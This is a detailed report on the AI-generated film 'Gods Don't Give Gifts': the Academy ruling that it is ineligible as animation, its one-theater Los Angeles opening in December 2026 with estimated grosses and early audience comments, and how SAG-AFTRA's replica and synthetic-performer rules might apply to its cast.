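
The number of theaters matters as much as the number of fans. If 75,000 tickets were spread across 1,000 theaters, each would sell only 75 and be nearly empty. Across 100 theaters, each would sell 750, which most would be happy with. On these assumptions, London's following suits a release in the cities where his fans are concentrated, and the voting map could help identify those cities. A release in 1,000 theaters would depend mainly on people who don't follow him.

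### Young people's resistance to AI films

Many of those people would have to be young, because young people were the core audience for the year's other films by YouTubers. On 19 November, Cheng (2026) reported in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* that young people had embraced AI for their own use but that many opposed it in films. Cheng's evidence included data gathered for the article by NRG, a firm that usually does audience research for studios.

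Estimating lost ticket sales from the opposition NRG found would require knowing exactly what it asked and how many people answered. Someone may object to studios replacing actors with AI and still be curious about one odd film. A question about "AI in movies" could bring to mind a cleaned-up background, a dead actor's face or a whole generated feature, and people may feel differently about each. People also sometimes pay for things they told pollsters they would avoid, and a young person who says an AI film sounds interesting may never buy a ticket.

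Cheng opens with Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old graduate from Nashville who saw Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August. Rampe thought an animated segment looked slightly wrong, then realized it was generative AI. He found it "really off-putting". Roth admitted to using AI in some scenes and was heavily criticized on social media.

Rampe had gone to see an ordinary horror film and came across AI partway through. Audiences won't be surprised that way at *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which has been labeled as AI-generated from the start. But Rampe disliked the images before he had confirmed they were AI-generated, complaining that the technology seemed to be imitating something, and labeling can't prevent that reaction. If many people react to generated images as he did, they will have to sit through 107 minutes of what bothered him in a single segment.

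The box office results available by November were not encouraging either. Dellinger noted that an AI-generated feature had flopped in Chinese theaters earlier in the year. One failure in another country, by a different director, is weak evidence about London's chances, but exhibitors had no example of a successful AI-generated film.

Still, a film can succeed even if most people don't want to see it. Fewer than one person in a hundred in the United States and Canada bought a ticket to *Iron Lung*. London could do very well with a small minority who like AI films or don't mind them. Widespread dislike is a bigger obstacle after the opening weekend, when a film has to attract people beyond its fans. People often go to the movies in groups, and one friend who refuses to watch AI can lead the whole group to pick something else.

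## The Academy's ruling that the film is not animation, November 2026

On 23 November 2026 the Academy published its list of the 38 animated features eligible for the 99th Academy Awards, which cover films released in 2026. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* was not on the list. IndieWire reported that the Academy's animation committee had rejected the film for failing to meet the category's definition of animation, which requires people to create the movement.

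### What the rules require

The Academy's rules define an animated film as one whose characters or objects get an illusion of life from "having movement created for them, by any human means". The Academy (2025) issued that wording for the previous year's Oscars. It still applied in 2026, since Cartoon Contender quoted the same phrase from the new rules in October. The 2025 rules also describe animation as "the craft of human creation and manipulation of images", used to get a performance out of inanimate objects, whereas in live action a camera records the crucial movement as it happens.

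Animation of the main character or characters must also appear in at least 75 percent of the film's running time, excluding credits. Filmmakers must send the Academy information showing how their film qualifies. Academy members who work in animation make up its Animation Branch, and the branch's executive committee settles questions of eligibility.

This definition was only in its second year. The Academy's *Special Rules for the Animated Feature Film Award* (2024) had required "a frame-by-frame technique", gave examples such as hand-drawn animation, stop-motion and computer animation, and didn't mention humans. The newer definition is looser about technique but requires a person. London's film might have had trouble under the old wording too, because video models usually generate the frames of a clip together and not one at a time, though Fable could have argued that this was a form of computer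 animation.

A separate rule on generative AI applies to every category. Under it, AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and voters are to consider how far "a human was at the heart of the creative authorship". For the 99th awards, the Academy added a right to ask filmmakers how they used AI and what humans contributed (*Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars*, 2026).

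The same announcement restricted acting awards to credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and writing awards to screenplays written by humans. It listed no comparable change for animation. Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* (2026) concluded that generative AI would probably not disqualify a film from the animated feature category. That was a reasonable guess, since the category's rules never mention AI, but the committee based its ruling on the words "human means".

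### The list and the committee's reason

The film's absence from the Academy's list, *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category*, would not by itself show that anyone had rejected it. Although the list was the longest ever, good films were missing for ordinary reasons, such as having no American distributor. Lang (2026) noted in *Oscars 2027* that the previous record was 35, set a year earlier.

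The 2025 rules also allow no more than 15 percent of a film's running time to appear online or on television before it opens in a theater. For London's film, that would be about 16 minutes. He had posted around a hundred shorts set in the same universe, so the limit could have mattered if he had reused much of that footage, but there are no reports that he did.

According to Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026), which relied on IndieWire, the Academy ruled that the film was not animation because it did not meet the definition's requirement that humans create the movement. The Academy's list contains only titles, and the published accounts don't explain how the committee applied the rule. It is therefore not publicly known whether the committee objected to video models in general or found that this crew had shown too little control over them.

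The committee may have had little time to decide, because the final deadline for submissions was 12 November, eleven days before the list came out. But the committee already knew the question was coming, since Fable had announced its Oscar bid in October.

### Did people create the movement?

Saatchi argues that the crew used AI as a creative tool and that it did not completely replace human creativity (El Khyat, 2026, *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race*). The rule's wording gives him some support, because "any human means" is broad and doesn't obviously exclude typing instructions to a model. London's crew planned the shots and chose among the results, and the editor's recutting could count as "manipulation of images". Cartoon Contender also pointed out that the credits list designers and animation leads, so people on the production held the usual jobs, at least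 by title.

The opposing argument starts from the word "movement". The model created the movement in this film, so someone who rejects nineteen versions of a shot and keeps the twentieth has exercised judgment, possibly very good judgment, but has not created its movement.

The Academy's definition of animation depends on one element of how a film is made, and this crew left that element to software. Choosing can be a large part of making art, and photographers often take hundreds of pictures to get one, but the definition doesn't consider whether the film is art or whether humans were responsible for it as a whole.

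A harder objection for the committee is that computers already create a lot of movement in films that everyone accepts as animation. Software calculates how cloth folds, hair swings and water splashes. Artists set the conditions, run the simulation and rerun it if they don't like the result. London's crew worked in a fairly similar way. Cartoon Contender noted before the ruling that Pixar's *Elemental* (2023) used neural style transfer, a machine-learning technique, on its fire characters.

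In ordinary computer animation the software moves the characters' coats, while in London's film it moved the characters themselves. The 75 percent test concerns a film's "primary subject or subjects", so the rules give some basis for treating a character's performance differently from a coat. The difference is still one of degree, and later films will probably fall in between. If an animator draws two key poses and a model fills in the frames between them, a person has created some of the movement, and the committee would have to decide whether that is enough.

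The 75 percent test doesn't settle London's case, because his film passes easily if generated movement counts as animation and has almost no animation otherwise. The test could matter for films that mix methods. Read literally, it would let a film qualify with generated footage of its main characters for up to a quarter of its running time, as long as animators made the rest.

Fable could also complain that the ruling contradicts the general rule on AI, because using AI plainly did harm this film's chances of a nomination. But the two rules can be reconciled, since the general rule covers how members judge an achievement, while the definition determines which films belong in the category. Similarly, a film shot entirely with actors can't compete as animation, even though the Academy doesn't object to the use of cameras.

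The committee's reading fits the text better than Fable's, mainly because the definition ties the human contribution to movement. But a committee more sympathetic to the film could have relied on the word "any" to read the definition differently. In October, Nick Spake of Cartoon Contender, who has written a history of animation at award shows, had called the definition too vague and said the Academy needed a clearer line on AI.

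Under the ruling, the film may be neither animation nor live action in the Academy's terms, because no camera captured its movement and, by the committee's reading, no human created that movement. But the general awards, such as directing, don't require a film to be either.

### Comparison with Apollo 10½ and Coyote vs. Acme

The committee had changed its mind about a film before. In September 2022 it refused Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½: A Space Age Childhood*, a Netflix film about growing up in the 1960s. The Academy wrote that it "does not feel that the techniques meet the definition of animation" and cited "extensive use" of live-action footage, according to Cartoon Brew's *Filmmakers React As Academy Claims 'Apollo 10 1/2' Isn't An Animated Film*.

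Linklater's team filmed actors for *Apollo 10 ½* and used the footage to guide the animation. GamesRadar's *Richard Linklater speaks out after the Academy rejects Apollo 10 ½* explained that none of the footage appears in the finished film. Tommy Pallotta, who led the animation, said the crew used rotoscoping, or tracing over filmed images, only for the characters' outlines. Solzy at the Movies' *Apollo 10 1/2 Ineligible for Best Animated Feature* (2022) objected that the Academy's reasoning would also exclude Disney's *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*, which used rotoscoping.

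Linklater and Netflix appealed, and after what the Austin Chronicle described as weeks of outrage, the Academy admitted the film. GamesRadar's *After being rejected by the Academy, Richard Linklater's Apollo 10 ½* reprinted a statement in which a spokesperson said the committee had reviewed "relevant background materials provided by the filmmakers". The committee also admitted two other films it had reconsidered, *Marcel the Shell with Shoes On* and *Eternal Spring*. *Apollo 10½* was not nominated.

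This precedent helps Fable on procedure, because it shows that the committee will sometimes reverse itself when it learns more about how a crew worked. It also shows that the animator doesn't have to invent the movement, since an artist who traces an actor takes much of the timing from the actor.

In *Apollo 10½*, both possible sources of the movement were human, since an actor walked across a room and an artist drew the walk. Linklater's materials could therefore resolve the committee's doubt by showing how much of the film artists had drawn. Fable's materials could show how carefully London's crew planned and selected its shots, which nobody disputes, but more detail about the process would also confirm that a model had generated the movement. The committee also judged Linklater's film before the Academy adopted the phrase "human means", so that decision is little help in interpreting the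 phrase.

A crew that filmed actors and used a model to transfer their movements to generated characters would have a stronger case than London's. That film might still not qualify as animation, because the rules distinguish animation from movement that a camera captures as it happens.

In October, a month before its ruling on London's film, the Academy ruled Dave Green's *Coyote vs. Acme* eligible. In the comedy, a live-action lawyer played by Will Forte helps the cartoon Wile E. Coyote sue the company whose products keep failing him. Some had doubted that the coyote was on screen enough. The Academy had turned down other hybrids, such as *Yogi Bear* and *The Smurfs*, under the 75 percent test. Lang (2026) explained in *'Coyote Vs. Acme' Shakes Up Animated Feature Oscar Race* that a shot counts even if only part of the frame is animated.

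The two decisions are consistent if the category depends on who made the characters move, even though a film full of real actors and places is eligible as animation and a film without a single photographed image is not. Nobody doubted that animators had moved the coyote, so the Academy only had to decide whether he was on screen enough. London's film had more than enough non-photographic imagery, so the dispute was only about who, or what, had created the movement.

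### What became of the appeal

Cartoon Contender reported on 23 November that Fable planned to appeal the decision and to continue its awards campaign regardless. Four days later, Qué!'s *La primera película hecha con IA generativa se queda sin Oscar* (2026) said that the studio was already preparing its case. Saatchi reportedly took a softer position afterwards, telling the trade publication Screen Daily that the team respected the decision.

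Respecting the decision would not rule out an appeal, but as of 5 December there was no public report that Fable had filed one or that the Academy had answered one. Inquisitr's account of the opening described the ruling without mentioning an appeal.

Fable may have had no way to appeal. The rules the Academy issued in 2025 include the sentence "No appeals are permitted", and its list of the main changes for 2026 doesn't mention removing it. If the ban was still in force, Fable could only have asked the committee informally to reconsider, with a weaker argument than Linklater's and a few weeks before voting on nominations.

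Waiting for the Academy to rewrite its definition probably wouldn't work either. Under the 2025 rules, a film submitted in any category can't compete in a later year, even in a different category. If that rule also carried over, a broader definition in 2027 could help London's next film but not *Gods Don't Give Gifts*.

### The remaining Oscar entries and the release

The team also entered the film for best director, adapted screenplay and visual effects, among other categories, according to El Khyat. The ruling doesn't affect those entries.

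The screenplay should have the least trouble with the AI rules, because London and Batchelor wrote it themselves. They presumably entered it as an adaptation because it draws on London's earlier shorts. The directing award has no special test for AI, so voters would apply the general rule and consider how much of the creative authorship was human. London has a decent argument, since he can point to a year of decisions about story, design, voices and editing.

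The film in some ways fits the visual effects category better than animation, which is consistent with London's description of generative AI as a new form of CGI. But members voting in the final round have to watch short reels that compare shots before and after the effects work. These reels usually start with what the camera recorded, and London's film has no camera footage. The crew could show its visual references and discarded versions instead, but many effects artists might not see that process as similar to their own work.

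Popular AI noted that the animation ruling does not settle how the Academy would treat a role in which a person supplies the voice and a model generates the movement. That question would arise if Grimes were considered for an acting nomination, though there are no reports that the team sought one.

The film's release schedule alone seems to rule it out for best picture. Last season, a contender had to play for seven days in at least 10 of the 50 largest American markets within 45 days of its first release, according to the Academy's *317 Feature Films in Contention for 98th Academy Awards*. Forty-five days after the film's first release on 4 December is 18 January, four days before its wide release, so it would miss the deadline unless the Academy relaxed the rule or Fable added cities earlier.

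The ruling makes the film much less likely to be nominated. In the animation category, 38 films were competing for five nominations, and the film's odds were already poor because animators have a large say in the nominations and many of them dislike generative AI. If this season is like the last one, it will compete with hundreds of films in the general categories, including the year's most admired live-action dramas.

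The ruling did not change the release dates. The Los Angeles run began eleven days later, as planned. The film still needed seven days in a theater to compete for the other awards.

The film's main loss was publicity. Fable had given up a Halloween opening to campaign for best animated feature, and now got much less in return. The Academy usually announces nominations in the second half of January, so a nomination could have given people who had never heard of London a reason to see the film just as it reached theaters across the country. The rejection also drew some attention, but those people mainly learned from it that the film was made with AI, which for many was already a reason to stay away.

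## The Los Angeles opening in December 2026, its box office and first reviews

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened on Friday, 4 December in one theater, the NoHo 7. Two days later, no one had reported how much it had earned, and no professional critic had published a review. A few people had left conflicting comments on the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

### One theater in North Hollywood

CBS News wrote in its headline that the film "hits theaters", in the plural, but the web address of the accompanying video refers to an opening in a "Los Angeles theater". Inquisitr also reported a single Los Angeles theater and called the engagement a qualifying run. None of the coverage mentions a second theater or another city. CBS's word "major" can't refer to the number of theaters, since one is the minimum.

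London's film probably played three times a day, possibly with a fourth showing on some nights, which makes between 21 and 28 showings over the week. Three a day is the Academy's minimum and a normal number for a film of this length at the NoHo 7. The schedules that Laemmle (2026) published for the theater in early May included *Deep Water*, another R-rated film of 107 minutes, at 1:30, 4:30 and 7:30 p.m., which would meet the Academy's conditions. On a Friday, four of the seven regular films had an extra showing at about 10 p.m.

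That would be a small part of the theater's business. Laemmle scheduled at least 23 showings there on the same Friday in May, so a film with three showings had about an eighth of the day's total.

The May program mixed studio films such as *The Devil Wears Prada 2* and *Project Hail Mary* with smaller ones and a festival screening. Laemmle's theaters have also hosted many qualifying runs. A theater like this risks little by booking an odd film for a week, because it has six other screens and its customers are used to unfamiliar titles. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of what a national chain would do, especially after AMC refused to show an AI-made short in February.

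### The most the film could have earned

Neither Inquisitr's account of the opening nor the articles that followed over the weekend gave any ticket sales. The missing figures meant very little on 6 December, because it was only the first Sunday of the run and four days of showings remained.

A box office figure may never appear, since London is distributing the film himself and small distributors don't have to report their sales. If he rented the screen for a flat fee, the theater would have even less reason to publish the takings. The filmmakers could announce the gross themselves, but they would be more likely to if it was good.

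The table below gives a rough estimate of how much the film could have earned, assuming that every seat sold at every showing for seven days at an average of $15 a ticket. The seat numbers are guesses, chosen to cover a small, a medium and a fairly large auditorium.

| Seats | Tickets, 3 showings a day | Gross | Tickets, 4 showings a day | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,100 | $31,500 | 2,800 | $42,000 |
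| 150 | 3,150 | $47,250 | 4,200 | $63,000 |
| 250 | 5,250 | $78,750 | 7,000 | $105,000 |

The film's maximum gross for the week was therefore about $30,000 to $105,000, unless the theater also showed it on a second screen. The real figure is almost certainly lower, because hardly any film fills a theater on a Tuesday afternoon, and matinee and senior discounts reduce the average ticket price. If a third of the seats sold in a 150-seat room with three showings a day, the week's gross would be about $16,000.

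Deadline projected that a *Hunger Games* film would lead the weekend box office with $21 million, according to an Inquisitr headline on opening night. Nine sold-out showings in the 150-seat room that weekend would bring in about $20,000, roughly a thousandth of that.

A sold-out week wouldn't cover much of the film's cost either. If London and the theater split the $47,250 evenly, his share would be $23,625, less than a year's full-time pay at California's minimum wage. The run was still worth having for the Oscar entry and the news coverage.

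### Why a sold-out week would reveal little

The week in Los Angeles was too small to test whether mainstream audiences would see the film, even if every seat sold, but the January release may do so. In a preview for the news site El-Balad, Tyler Brooks (2026) called the theatrical release "a real test of whether mainstream moviegoers will show up".

A high per-theater average could easily mislead. If the film sold out its first weekend in the 150-seat room, it would average about $20,000. London could then accurately say that his film had earned more than three times as much per theater as *Iron Lung*, which averaged about $6,000 in its opening weekend, but *Iron Lung* was playing in 3,015 theaters. *Backrooms* averaged over $23,000 in 3,442 theaters, more than London's film could earn in that room with every seat full.

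Another way to judge a sold-out week is to apply its sales rate to the United States and Canada. Greater Los Angeles has about 13 million people, so 3,150 tickets would be about 24 for every 100,000 residents. At that rate, the two countries would buy about 92,000 tickets. At $12 each, closer to the national average, those tickets would bring in about $1.1 million. If 1,000 theaters showed the film four times a day for a week, each showing would draw three or four people on average.

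That estimate could be much too low, because the NoHo 7 could sell only as many tickets as it had seats, even if 30,000 people in Los Angeles had wanted to see the film that week. After a sellout, an exhibitor couldn't tell from the gross alone whether the film would be a hit or a flop nationally. The speed of sales might help a little. If all 21 showings sold out within an hour of going on sale, that would suggest many people had missed out.

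The estimate could also be too high, because Los Angeles isn't a typical city for this film. The NoHo 7 is near the headquarters of the Television Academy, which awards the Emmys, and a few miles from the Disney and Warner Bros. studios in Burbank. Many people who live or work nearby, including animators, have a professional reason to see an AI-generated feature. For a week it was also the only theater showing the film, so London's keenest fans in San Diego or San Francisco had to go there too. In January most of these people would be spread across many theaters or would already have seen the film.

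The run was also too short for a second weekend, when recommendations start to matter more. *Iron Lung* and *Obsession* took similar amounts in their first weekends, but *Obsession* went on to earn more than six times as much in the United States and Canada. A seven-day run can't show whether London's film would last as *Obsession* did, however many people come.

Poor sales would be somewhat more informative than good ones because London, with a large online following, national television coverage and only one theater to fill, had unusually favorable conditions for selling a few thousand tickets. Half-empty showings on Friday and Saturday evenings would give exhibitors in cities with fewer fans good reason to worry, though empty seats at weekday matinees would mean much less.

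### The first reviews

Camp (2026) reported on 6 December that no critics' reviews had appeared, and expected critics to review the film when it opened more widely in January. The conservative site Townhall published the article, *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, and the Baltimore radio station WCBM reposted it the same day.

Critics often hold their reviews of a film with a qualifying run until it opens elsewhere, and a distributor may ask them to, so the absence of reviews isn't a bad sign in itself. Fable had planned presentations for critics in October, so some may already have seen the film. But during the first weekend, the public had only the filmmakers' descriptions, news reports and comments from ordinary viewers.

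Camp quoted three audience comments from Rotten Tomatoes, two of which gave opposite verdicts. One viewer called the film "Boring, bad visuals, poor script writing, absence of logic" and asked the filmmakers never to do it again. Another found it "Bold, unsettling, and deeply resonant" and thought that people who dismissed it as AI slop had missed the point. The second viewer said the voice acting and the care taken over each character and scene created a real connection.

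The third comment is the most useful, because its writer professed to love AI content and still didn't enjoy the film. They thought it looked mostly beautiful and admired its ambition, but found the story so thin that they felt sleepy at times, and called it "Not a bad film but a boring movie". Their criticism is less likely to reflect a dislike of AI or loyalty to London than other viewers' opinions might be.

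The complaint about the script is also a complaint about human work, whereas a model generated the pictures this viewer admired. One comment can't establish that the script is weak, but it is awkward for a campaign that has promoted the story to exhibitors and the public as the human part. The favorable viewer singled out the voice actors, whose work is also human. Responding to the Academy's decision, Saatchi said he was excited for people to "be moved emotionally in the cinema". By that standard, the film succeeded with one of these three viewers and apparently failed with the other two.

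It would be understandable if the film bored some viewers, because London built his audience with very short films, in which a strange creature or an unexplained machine can hold attention by itself. A feature has to give people a reason to keep watching after the novelty wears off. The four stories average less than 27 minutes each, since the 107-minute running time also includes the frame story that connects them. That is only a little longer than London's 20-minute short *The Patchwright*, but people watch all four in one sitting, and each new story has to win their interest again.

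According to Inquisitr, one of the film's vignettes shows a man and a mollusk fighting to the death in a virtual world. The frame story, according to published descriptions, has a figure like the biblical prophet Jeremiah, who rails against a world run on AI. Brooks quoted a warning from the film that first accuses its listeners of conquering worlds without mastering themselves, then continues, "you ripped your souls from flesh and stuffed them into machines". The film reportedly ends with a scene that restores some humanity to this world.

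London told The Hollywood Reporter that he was deliberately taking arguments against AI to an extreme and "playfully adding to the noise". The speeches probably work as satire only if viewers notice that playfulness, and otherwise just sound pompous, but a couple of quoted lines aren't enough to judge. A critic who had watched the whole film could say whether the sermon develops over the four stories or repeats itself, which would also help explain why some viewers lost interest.

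### How far to trust the audience comments

Camp pointed out that it was impossible to know whether the three commenters had attended. Rotten Tomatoes lets people rate films without proving that they bought a ticket. It marks some ratings as verified, usually because the person bought the ticket through a participating seller. Someone who paid at the theater's own box office might not get that mark, so a missing mark doesn't show that a reviewer didn't attend.

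The third viewer mentioned watching the film "in a theater", which is a small sign that they were there. Someone who had watched only the trailer could have written the other two comments. With 150 seats and three showings a day, at most 900 people could have seen the film on Friday and Saturday, and probably far fewer did. Millions had watched the trailer, so even if only a tiny share of them posted a rating, they could outnumber the people who had been to the NoHo 7.

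Opponents of AI films may post low ratings to discourage theaters from showing them, and enthusiasts may post high ratings to prove the opponents wrong. The crew is large enough that ratings from its members and their friends could also affect an early score, though there is no evidence that they posted any.

Camp also chose which comments to quote. One is hostile, one favorable and one mixed, a range a reporter would want for an article about what people were saying, so readers can't tell from them how common each view was. "Mixed" describes the three comments fairly, but they don't show that two thirds of the audience was bored.

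Praise from people who saw the film before it opened would need similar caution. Fable's October plans included screenings for Academy members as well as the presentations for critics. The hosts of a private screening choose the guests, who have usually paid nothing and may know the filmmakers. Their opinions can be sincere and well informed, but they are weak evidence of what someone who paid $15 and had never heard of London would think of the film.

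### What is known about the January release

The wider release is due to begin on 22 January 2027, 43 days after the Los Angeles run ends. AceShowbiz's *Zack London's Gods Don't Give Gifts Gets New Trailer*, published as the film opened, reported a second trailer and called 22 January a new release date. The word "new" is weak evidence that the filmmakers had hoped to open more widely in December and then postponed, though the writer may have meant only that the date was newly announced.

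The later date has practical advantages because theaters give most of their screens to big holiday films in December and usually have more room by late January. *Iron Lung* opened on 30 January, and London's film will open at almost the same time of year.

By 6 December, no outside distributor had been named and no theater count was public. The best news for the filmmakers was still a report, relayed by Inquisitr, that some big, unnamed chains had said they would play the film.

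Such a promise could mean a small test, like Cinemark's of *Iron Lung*, or a chain's whole circuit, as Regal offered. The three largest American chains, AMC, Regal and Cinemark, each have very roughly 300 to 550 theaters in the United States. Even if one of them booked *Gods Don't Give Gifts* in every theater, London would need other exhibitors to reach the about 600 theaters of a wide release.

A chain can also limit its risk by giving a film very few showings. For London, a single evening showing in several hundred theaters might work better than a full schedule, because his fans would all attend the same showing at each theater and leave fewer empty seats. The release would also look wider than it was, because a theater that plays a film once a night counts the same in the total as one that plays it five times a day on two screens.

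The filmmakers' plan sounds more gradual than "wide release" suggests. On the Gods Don't Give Gifts web page, where fans vote for their cities, the filmmakers say that where the film plays first is "up to the people who show up". That describes a release that starts in some places and spreads to others if enough people ask. The page had no list of theaters.

The two plans could be combined, with chains booking the film in many cities on 22 January and the votes deciding where it goes next. A gradual release would be safer. London could start with the cities where he has the most fans, and good reviews or strong sales there could persuade other theaters to book the film. But a gradual release would lose some of the benefit of national publicity, since people who read about the film in January might find it wasn't playing near them.

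Exhibitors often settle their schedules only in the last week or two before a film opens, so the lack of a theater list in early December was not alarming. A named theater chain or advance ticket sales in several cities would be much better evidence of a wide release than the date on the trailer.

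## How unions and filmmakers responded

By 6 December 2026, neither SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, nor the Animation Guild, which represents artists at the large Los Angeles animation studios, appeared to have commented publicly on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. Inquisitr's and Camp's reports on the opening quote nobody from either union, or from the Writers Guild, the Directors Guild or IATSE, which represents film crews.

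A film in one theater gives unions little reason to respond, and they have little leverage over a producer they have no contract with, so their silence doesn't mean they accept the film. SAG-AFTRA has said a lot about AI in general, and its contract with the studios shows which parts of London's method it would have grounds to challenge.

### SAG-AFTRA on AI in general

In September 2025, after talk of Hollywood agents representing a computer-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood, SAG-AFTRA said it was "opposed to the replacement of human performers by synthetics". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*, the union also objected that the program behind the character was trained on the work of countless professionals, and referred to "stolen performances".

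SAG-AFTRA raised the issue of consent again when ByteDance released the video model Seedance 2.0. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos* reports that the union joined the Motion Picture Association in condemning the model, which could imitate films such as *The Lord of the Rings*. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* quotes a union spokesperson who welcomed the Trump administration's framework and said that members' performances, voices and likenesses were "not raw material to be used without consent".

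None of this concerned London's film. The union's complaint about replacing actors applies only partly to the film, because human actors voiced all the characters. Its complaint about using performers' work without permission may apply more, since a video model generated every face and movement.

### Replicas and synthetics in the 2026 contract

SAG-AFTRA and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the big studios and streamers, announced a new agreement on 2 May 2026, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The union's members ratified it with 91.4 percent in favor, Screen Daily reported. It runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030.

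The agreement has different rules for copies of real actors and invented characters. A digital replica reproduces the voice or likeness of an identifiable performer, and the rules depend on whether the producer hired that performer for the film. A "synthetic", which the previous contract called a synthetic performer, passes for a real person but does not resemble anyone in particular and is not voiced by a human. The table combines the basic rules in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) with the changes listed in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

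| | Replica of an actor hired for the film | Replica of an actor not hired for the film | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Normally 48 hours before a session to create it | No fixed period | To the union, on a strict schedule |
| Consent | The actor's, signed separately, with a reasonably specific description of the use | The actor's, in writing before use, with a similar description | No actor to ask, so the union bargains |
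| Pay | The days the actor would have worked in person, with some exceptions | At least the minimum day rate, new in 2026 | Open to bargaining |
| Residuals (payments for later showings) | Yes, if the same work in person would have earned them | Yes on the same condition, new in 2026 | None set |

The minimum day rate is roughly $1,300. If a producer hires an actor for one day and then uses a replica for work that would have taken the actor four more days, the producer owes four more days' pay. Actors on large flat fees get nothing extra, and neither does anyone whose existing pay would have covered the additional days.

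SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, explains that an actor's consent to a digital replica must be for a specific project. A producer who wants to use the replica in another film usually has to ask again later, not when first hiring the actor. The main exception is a planned series such as a trilogy. According to the guide, an invented face can also require consent. If a producer prompts a model for a character with a named actor's eyes or nose, and that feature in the result resembles the actor's own, the producer has to bargain with the actor.

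SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement makes synthetics harder to use. Producers say they don't intend to put one in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value", and they have to show that value over both a live actor and a replica of a real one. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the contract doesn't define the phrase. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that a disputed case would take about a month and that the uncertainty would deter producers.

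Many people had expected the union to ask instead for a fixed charge, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". A production using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios wouldn't accept this because using synthetic performers was still hypothetical for them. The compromise leaves a lot for arbitrators to decide, but they can award more than a human actor would have earned, so a producer can't count on breaking the rule and paying only those wages later.

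### How the terms would apply to Grimes

Grimes recorded the voice of Zayinth Alda and authorized an AI-generated likeness without payment. Under the 2026 terms, Alda isn't a synthetic, because the filmmakers cast a real person in the role and that person speaks the lines. The generated image would probably count as a replica of an actor hired for the film. The 2023 text might have excluded a face generated without a scan, because it required the actor to physically take part in making such a replica, but the 2026 agreement covers such faces.

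On this reading, a producer bound by the contract would have needed Grimes to sign a separate consent describing how her image would be used. Her public support for the film and her help with Alda's mask suggest that she would have signed it. The producer would also have had to estimate how many days she would have spent playing the scene on a set, probably one for a cameo, and pay her for them unless a fee for the recording session already covered that. Nobody outside the production can tell whether using her likeness for free would have broken the rules without knowing whether she received such a fee.

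Alda's mechanical-looking mask may exempt the producer from SAG-AFTRA's rules on using a replica. A footnote in the union's 2023 agreement waives the consent and pay requirements for scenes in which the performer "is not recognizable (e.g., a masked character)." If audiences couldn't recognize Grimes on screen, the producer might owe her nothing for the image, even though the campaign used her name to promote the character. She could argue that her voice makes the character recognizable, but the voice is a real recording, and the footnote doesn't specify how to treat a masked character with a famous voice.

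The footnote also affects the question Popular AI raised about sequels. If Alda is recognizably Grimes, a producer would need new written consent to reuse the image and would have to negotiate a fee of at least the day rate. If not, the producer could argue that neither requirement applies.

The rest of the cast would get even less from the AI rules. Actors such as Ben Kersley and Sam Dale voiced characters with generated faces. These characters aren't replicas as long as their faces don't copy anyone's. They aren't synthetics either, because humans voice them and many characters on Niiro Cradle don't look human. Silent, human-looking extras come closest to the contract's definition of a synthetic.

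This is a weakness in the contract from an actor's point of view. In a live-action version of the same story, an actor playing a dealer from the slums would spend days on set in makeup. A producer could instead hire that actor to record the voice, perhaps in an afternoon, and generate the body, apparently without having to justify the choice to the union. Voice actors in ordinary animation have always worked this way, so whether the actor has lost anything depends on whether the producer would otherwise have filmed the role.

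SAG-AFTRA's terms apply only if the production signed a contract with the union, and the published accounts don't mention one. The free use of a likeness and the crew's spread across Stockholm and Romania are slight evidence that there was no contract, though American union productions also hire abroad. A cast member's union status would be better evidence, because SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for producers without a contract, but the reports don't give it.

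In October the union also put to a vote a separate television animation agreement with stronger AI protections (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*). That agreement wouldn't cover a film made for theaters, even if the producer calls it animation.

### Fincher and other filmmakers

In November, filmmakers and fans argued much more about David Fincher than about London. Fincher, who directed *Fight Club* and *The Social Network*, used AI on *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, a follow-up to Quentin Tarantino's *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*. In *David Fincher Is All In On A.I. In Filmmaking*, Franklin (2026) wrote that a Los Angeles Times article about Fincher's film had set off a "Film Twitter implosion".

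In The Playlist's *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t “Hurting Cinema”* (2026), Fincher described the digital alterations in his film, denied that AI was harming cinema and said he didn't understand why people's "bowels are in an uproar". Camp exaggerated in summing up the dispute as "David Fincher vs everyone", since Franklin names Steven Soderbergh as another director who has embraced AI.

Fincher's defense is of limited help to London, because someone can accept his changes to a film shot with actors and still reject a film in which no one was filmed. But the anger at Fincher also suggests that using less AI wouldn't have spared London a fight. Eli Roth's critics also objected to the AI in *Ice Cream Man*, though he used it in only some scenes.

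Some filmmakers' comments were about AI in general rather than *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. Guillermo del Toro, the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, told NPR in October 2025 that he would rather die than use generative AI. Seth Rogen spoke about the worry over AI in Hollywood while promoting his animated film *Tangles* at Cannes, according to The A.V. Club.

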